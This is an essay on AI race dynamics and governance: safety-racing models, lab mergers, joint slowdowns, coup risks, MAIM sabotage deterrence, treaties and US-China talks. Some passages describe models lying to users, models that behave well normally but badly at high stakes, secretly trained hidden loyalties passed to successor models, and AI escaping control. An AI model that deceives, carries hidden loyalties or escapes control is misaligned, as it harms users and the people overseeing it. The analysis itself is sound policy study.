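When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each does best by choosing a safety level of s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. A team bears the consequences of its own carelessness only when it wins, which happens less often with more competitors, while cutting corners still improves its chance of winning just as much.

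The next table shows the resulting chance of disaster for μ = 1.

| Teams | Complete enemies (e = 1) who know nothing | Complete enemies who each know their own capability | Half-enemies (e = 0.5) who know nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

Teams' knowledge of their capabilities increases the danger here. A team that learns it is weak can hope to win only by dropping precautions, and stronger teams have to allow for that. If every team knows every capability, the leader takes as much care as its lead permits, setting s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With these numbers, the average danger for complete enemies is the same whether each team knows every capability or only its own. The danger still rises with the number of teams, because the leader's lead tends to be smaller when there are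 more of them.

Skill also matters. If μ were 4, four complete enemies who knew nothing would take every precaution, because differences in skill would usually decide the race and skipping precautions would rarely change who won.

These percentages depend entirely on the chosen values and don't predict anything about real companies. The model assumes that the first team takes the only prize, as in the theory that the leader will pull away for good, and that precautions can remove all danger. A lone team is perfectly safe in this model because it has nobody to beat.

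China would still be in the race after an American merger. If four American companies merged and one Chinese rival remained, the two teams would probably be very hostile to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are bitter competitors, but presumably few of their staff think the other company's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. Merging the companies would therefore end only the less hostile part of the competition. That should still reduce the danger, but by less than going from five teams to one does in the model.

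In the model, a law would also be a simpler remedy. If it made every team it covered put the same extra effort into safety, it would lower all their scores equally and leave the same team in front. The companies could then be careful without losing ground to one another, though a Chinese team outside the law would gain on all of them.

### Do competitors make each other safer?

Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies also have reasons to compete on safety. They can examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and win customers with more trustworthy products. The racing model, whose teams have no customers, includes none of this.

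One commenter had seen little sign of companies competing on safety. The commenter said companies had felt pressure to publish a policy on dangerous capabilities, but not to publish a good one, and several had none. A later reply in the same thread cited models that plainly lied to users. Many users, including the writer, switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Customers punish some faults they notice, but a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly when the stakes are high would keep its customers until it was too late. Competition is therefore more likely to help with visible faults than with the hidden ones that worry safety researchers most.

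The commenter also argued that fewer projects would be safer even if nobody raced, because each project is another chance of disaster. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a system that escapes control, one project carries a 5 percent risk and four carry about 19 percent. A careful project that succeeds three months before a reckless one loses control of its system may not be able to protect anybody.

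The reply in defence of Davidson and Hadshar's post was that one good project may save the others by finding and sharing a way to make AI reliable, or by producing experimental evidence of danger that even competitors would have to take seriously. On this view, closing four of the five best laboratories would make such a discovery less likely. The commenter doubted that companies would hand over valuable secrets.

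This disagreement is partly about whether attack or defence gets easier as AI improves. The person arguing for several projects conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. Until then, the extra attempts at safety research that come from having several projects are probably worth having, but nobody knows how long that period will last.

### Slowing down together

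A single project can stop whenever its leaders decide to, but several companies can stop only together, because one that stops alone loses customers and staff to the rest. In November 2026, the heads of two leading American companies published plans for stopping together.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow the feedback in which AI improves AI, but Amodei opposes a general pause. If the wait delayed American developers by its full length, a lead of five to eight months would shrink by between a quarter and three-fifths. It would shrink less if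 Chinese developers, who learn a good deal from American models, slowed down too.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement among the companies rather than a law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports. The companies would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Such an agreement is hard to enforce if competitors can't agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without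 making it better at predicting text.

A joint slowdown may also be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They claimed that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, which should help the defendants to the extent that they did only that.

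Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law allows. Such guidance would probably be enough to let companies share test results or warnings about distillation, but it is much less likely to protect an agreement to delay releasing models.

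A law like Amodei's avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made an agreement with one another. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), and large developers can afford such rules more easily than small ones. The law would need Congress, but so would a single national project, because merging the leading companies would destroy the competition that antitrust law protects. If Congress can create a national project, it can also make several companies wait.

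A single national project might slow AI progress unintentionally. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post considered this the most important argument for a single project and compared it to nuclear fusion. The commenter said that researchers tried many fusion designs in the 1960s, until supporters of one large, expensive type of reactor won most of the government funding and progress became very slow. Another commenter thought that fusion was simply hard and had centralised as a result. A slowdown would give researchers more time to study the dangers of AI, but it would also slow safety research, and China would continue at its own speed.

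### Who could stop a coup?

A single project would give its leaders more power than the head of any AI company has now. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how they might use it to seize control of a state. AI could take the place of many of the soldiers and officials whose help plotters need. The paper describes several ways this might happen:

- A head of state could order military AI systems that openly obey one person instead of the law.
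- A developer could secretly train models to favour a small group. If those models then helped to build their successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on until it reached the armed forces.
- A few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

Rival developers make the last two harder. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models, so legislators, courts and journalists can buy AI nearly as capable as the plotters'. Specialists at a competing company also know how to look for a hidden loyalty and have a strong incentive to expose one. The paper recommends that the armed forces buy AI from several companies, so that a traitor at one of them cannot control all of it. It also advises against centralising development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

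A single project could try to imitate these protections. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that it might let many companies adapt and sell its models, and accept limits on political lobbying. But a company in a competitive market has to sell to survive. A single project would sell only because its rules required it, and its leaders could change those rules once they had enough power.

Having several companies does not fully protect a country either. Each one adds a chief executive and a group of engineers who might misuse its AI, and they can use fierce competition as an excuse to skip internal checks. If AI speeds up AI research, one company could also pull far ahead of the others. Davidson and Hadshar propose requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage but create more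 copies of advanced models for a foreign state to steal.

Competing companies are also better at checking each other than at checking the government, as Anthropic's disputes with Washington showed. Still, Anthropic could refuse publicly and go to court. If the government owned the only project, no outside company would be able to refuse. One commenter thought the answer depended mainly on whom the president would appoint to run the national project, and expected someone who wouldn't take the dangers seriously.

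Nobody has tried a coup like this, and much of the argument is conjecture, though the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model. The argument also depends on people staying in control of their AI. Another commenter pointed out that if AI is likely to escape control, its owner matters less than how careful the first successful project is. Disagreement over a single project probably comes more from differing estimates of that risk than from anything else. People who think AI is likely to escape want as few attempts to build it as possible, while those who doubt it worry more about who gives the orders.

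### Two laboratories and one government

Some arrangements fall between one project and many. In one suggestion from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's post, a central body would do all the pre-training and test the results for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt its models and sell them. Nobody would race to train the largest model, and the central body could not charge monopoly prices or use its AI to influence politics. However, if the companies received the weights, each would have a copy to guard, which would again give thieves more targets. The companies could avoid this by working on the central body's computers, but they would then depend on it completely.

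One government could also have two laboratories, as the United States does for nuclear weapons. At first Los Alamos designed all of them. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb, so he and Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, campaigned for a second laboratory to compete with it. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed this, partly because it would take scientists away from Los Alamos. The commission gave way when the Air Force backed Teller, and the new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

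Opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore did not help the United States build the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale device two months after Livermore opened, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. Livermore later designed a warhead light enough for the Polaris submarine missile, which entered service in 1960. The two laboratories also came to review each other's weapons. This has been especially useful since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, because designers can get a second opinion from experts who did not work on the same weapon.

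The arrangement also made testing easy to stop. When President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, the order covered both laboratories, and neither had to trust the other to obey it. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union began testing again in September 1961. But the government's own scientists had fought a ban. In 1957 Lawrence, Teller and a colleague told Eisenhower that further tests would let them make bombs with very little fallout, which made him more reluctant to give up testing. Even when both laboratories are public, they compete for money and attention, and their directors promote their own causes.

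For AI, two laboratories would be much easier to guard than four companies. If each had a 10 percent risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 19 percent instead of 34. Each laboratory would have to reduce its risk to 5.1 percent to match a single project with a 10 percent risk. Specialists at one laboratory could also examine the other's models for hidden loyalties. But having two laboratories would be a weak protection against a president, since the same government would pay for both and could dismiss both directors. Los Alamos and Livermore never had private customers. An AI laboratory without private customers would lose the revenue that now pays for most frontier research, and people outside the government would lose access to its models.

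In a later reply, one of the defenders of Davidson and Hadshar's post judged that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. That seems a reasonable guess, but a government doesn't need to close companies now. It can first impose strict security and common waiting periods on the existing companies, then merge them later if those measures fail. Recreating independent competitors would be much harder once a national project had their researchers, their chips and influence with the president.

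## What follows if several states have frontier models?

Congress could merge the American AI companies or make them all wait before using a stronger model, but it could not do either to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. China's best models are only months behind America's, so two states are already at or near the frontier. People disagree about whether the United States should try to change that or accept it.

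### For and against a balance

The main argument for several states having frontier models is that no government could dominate all the others. If an American president used AI to coerce allies, those allies could turn to another country with comparable systems. Smaller states would also have more choice. A ministry that can run either American or Chinese models can more easily refuse bad terms than one with a single possible supplier.

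Such a balance might not last, because a lead of a few months could grow very quickly if AI takes over AI research.

More states with frontier models also means more racing, probably between competitors more hostile to each other than the American companies are. Thieves can steal model weights from the country with the weakest security, and the US government cannot make a Chinese laboratory protect its weights. Each additional national project adds another chance that a system escapes control or that an army misuses one, and the harm could easily spread to other countries.

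Two AI powers are clearly better than one for a small country worried about losing access. Whether they are better for the world as a whole depends on whether domination or accidents are the greater danger, and on what a state does when it thinks it is losing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that expects to lose the AI race can speed up, steal the leading state's models, negotiate or attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

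*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a policy built around this danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent domination, and that if every power expects this, none has much reason to seek such domination. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

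The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin with covert interference in a rival's training runs, move on to overt cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

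The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. The United States and China could both want this. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues call the combination a "Multipolar Strategy". Several states would keep advanced AI, and each would remain able to disrupt the others' most dangerous projects. The researchers hope this standoff would eventually give way to slow development of superintelligence under joint supervision.

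MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival had finished building its AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This advice is hard to reconcile with the strictest security against theft, because keeping every foreign agency out of a data centre would also prevent them from watching or disrupting it.

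### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that a government could tell when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, so a rival never has an obvious moment to respond. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also question whether states can see one another's progress in time.

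Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. States could also agree to inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping frontier development much earlier, argues that relying on inspections is circular, because a state is supposed to win them by threatening sabotage but needs them to know when sabotage is justified. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its computers are serving customers or designing the next model.

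The reply about vague thresholds is stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Uncertainty can make a rival more careful. But an attack on a power grid is a distinct event, whereas companies already automate a bit more of their research every month. A government could cross the line without noticing, and its rival could strike over something that government considered ordinary business.

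Sabotage might also fail. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last undamaged copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them.

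The defence of MAIM is that even delaying a rival is useful, since a state that has to protect itself against sabotage has less to spend on research. That would help the other state catch up, but it wouldn't necessarily deter anyone. A government that believes it is about to gain control of the world will put up with a few months' delay. Its rival would have to threaten much wider harm to change its mind, which would raise the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney add that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

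Hendrycks and Khoja reply that building superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce it. They are right that a frightened state might attack anyway, but history suggests that states are very reluctant to attack a major power. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but when American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, they decided against it, although China had no bomb yet. If leaders come to share these fears, covert sabotage of American or Chinese AI projects seems quite likely, and missile strikes on data centres much less likely.

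Some researchers at RAND would rather make losing the AI race less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for countries to make their AI industries more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience and mutual restraint in place of threats of preventive war. A state that is confident its nuclear forces and essential networks would survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack, and it doesn't need to know what is happening inside the rival's laboratories. But resilience may not be enough if superintelligence proves as powerful as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

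### Does a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from what supporters of a race already believe. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They then argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might attack first. If it could steal the technology instead, the leader would gain little by racing.
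- An AI able to defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very fast to give its owner such an advantage, which would leave little time to make it safe.
- The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

If these dangers are bad enough, both states would rather hold back together than race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if the other holds back and race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does.

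In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to list each pair of payoffs in reverse order, but only this reading fits their description.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9. On these numbers, even poor inspections could provide enough trust for a treaty.

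The result changes a lot with the numbers. In the table below, mutual restraint is still worth 10 and a race between both 1, but the other values vary. All the rows except the top one are invented.

| What a state believes | Value of racing alone | Value of holding back while the rival races | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's example | 2 | 0 | 11% |
| Winning is almost as good as mutual restraint | 9 | 0 | 50% |
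| Winning is almost as good, and losing is terrible | 9 | −9 | 91% |
| Winning is better than mutual restraint | 12 | 0 | No amount is enough |

The answer therefore depends on how dangerous winning the race would be. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but later conclude that the assumptions behind a race make the probability "high". Their reasoning shows only that it would be higher than with slow progress. War also seems less likely than they suggest, because a rational government that wants to survive has good reason not to bomb a nuclear power.

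The paper does expose a weakness in Aschenbrenner's position. Someone who expects a short lead in superintelligence to let the United States find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons can't also assume that the rival will wait for this to happen. The argument is much weaker against people who hope for less from a lead, such as time to repair software before Chinese hackers can attack it. According to an article in Lawfare, AI capabilities will probably spread even faster than earlier weapons did, and the competition will probably have no end point. In that case the leader gains less, and the rival has less reason to attack.

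Katzke and Futerman think a treaty is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from civilian AI. Their argument was always doubtful, and it looks weaker in 2026 because the leading companies build their most advanced models partly to sell them, and the data centres that serve customers can also run research. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the computers are doing, which could reveal commercial or military secrets. A treaty that limited total computing would be easier to check, but it would also restrict much more ordinary business. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but a model can't show that governments would trust the inspections.

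### China starts to guard its own models

China has also begun to treat AI as something to keep from a rival. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss restricting access to the country's most advanced models. The officials were also considering using national security law to prosecute people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. This was soon after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models and then relented. Zafar adds that Mythos had made officials worry about China's own computer security.

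The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither plan has been officially confirmed. In April, Chinese regulators stopped Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up, for $2 billion, which is a firmer sign of Beijing's attitude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

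In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicts that China's most powerful models will probably not remain free to download. This is plausible, since a government that considers a model dangerous in foreign hands will not want the weights published. But publishing weights has won Chinese companies customers around the world, and Beijing would lose some of the influence that brings if it closed the best models. Americans would then have fewer Chinese hacking tools to worry about, but Beijing could withhold the next version of Qwen from countries that use it as insurance against an American cut-off.

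### Can the middle powers build their own?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with good researchers, data and computers but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. The paper doesn't give a fixed list of members, though most of its examples are European. Its 29 contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and several are at Oxford.

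Some argue that countries other than the United States and China face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut them off or change the terms. If they avoid it, they fall behind economically and militarily. National companies working separately would duplicate expensive equipment, while a partnership would pay for training once, however many countries used the model.

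The cost would still be large. The blueprint projects that the cost of one leading training run will rise from about $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the computing cluster for it from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. The training estimate leaves out staff, and a laboratory needs many experiments and several runs to stay competitive. The estimate for a single run may also be too low, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

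For computing power, the contributors point to more than €20 billion in EU commitments and five planned European sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That money would buy roughly one leading cluster at 2028 prices. In October 2025, the known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had the combined computing power of 79,000 Nvidia H100s, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for one Huawei site at Horinger. Most of the chips would also come from American companies, so the US government could still hold the project back.

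The blueprint is more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that includes people who left years ago for American companies, and a partnership would have to persuade them to give up excellent salaries and more computing power. The blueprint expresses hope that some would come for the chance to develop AI more responsibly.

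International projects have a mixed record. Airbus ended America's dominance of the market for large airliners, while the fusion reactor ITER is many years late. The blueprint calls for a few central sites and managers who can act without waiting for every government to agree. That would help, but governments that pay billions usually want jobs and contracts at home. A partnership could probably build a useful model, though one some way behind the best American models. That would protect its members if America suddenly cut off access.

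Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* explores a different kind of partnership, led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that once ran most of the world's communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would ban large training runs outside the project unless it gave permission. China could join later as an ordinary member, and countries that stayed out but followed the rules would get a share of the profits.

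The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together have 15 percent, just enough to reach two-thirds of the votes with the United States if all nine agreed. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres. The treaty would thus give allies the power to stop a dangerous project, a power that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to seek through sabotage.

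Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to reach AGI could become more powerful than any existing government, so its voting rules might matter a great deal. If several democracies shared control, it would be harder for one leader to become a dictator, and a temporary agreement would let them design a better arrangement later. The note also recommends giving countries outside the project large benefits and believable promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty.

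Those promises would be the hardest part. China's main rival would have most of the votes in the project, which could cut China out of AI trade if it trained its own frontier models without permission. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would trust American assurances about superintelligence, and China has no more reason to. The United States might refuse too, since it would be giving eight allies a switch that could stop American data centres. Forethought describes both notes as work in progress, and the Intelsat plan's author has become more hesitant about it, partly because AI may speed up its own development less than expected.

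### Does a lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic expects a large American lead to help bring China into agreements on AI. A country that is well ahead can offer to share some of its technology, and China would have more reason to accept limits because it would expect to lose otherwise.

But a lead gives the United States less reason to accept them. China might also suspect that an agreement would leave it permanently in second place, especially after Amodei called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman add that China would be more likely to attack if it had no hope of catching up. On their account, a close race is the least likely to provoke an attack, but it leaves neither side time for caution. They conclude that the two countries should agree not to race at all.

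The nuclear record partly supports both sides. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place them under international control, but only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bombs. In 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads, the two countries agreed to stop most nuclear testing. They first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A lead evidently doesn't rule out agreement, but the leading country may not accept limits on the weapons that put it ahead until its rival has nearly caught up.

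In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

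In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for another summit. Officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry confirmed a first AI dialogue had taken place as part of the trade negotiations. The two sides then agreed to set up the channel and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to a Reuters report relayed in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

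The announced results are a series of meetings and a communication channel. They include no inspections and no limits on training or models. The talks have also run through trade officials, who don't command the spies and soldiers who would carry out sabotage. A working channel could still be valuable without a treaty. If a large American training run failed mysteriously, Washington could ask Beijing about it before deciding it was under attack.
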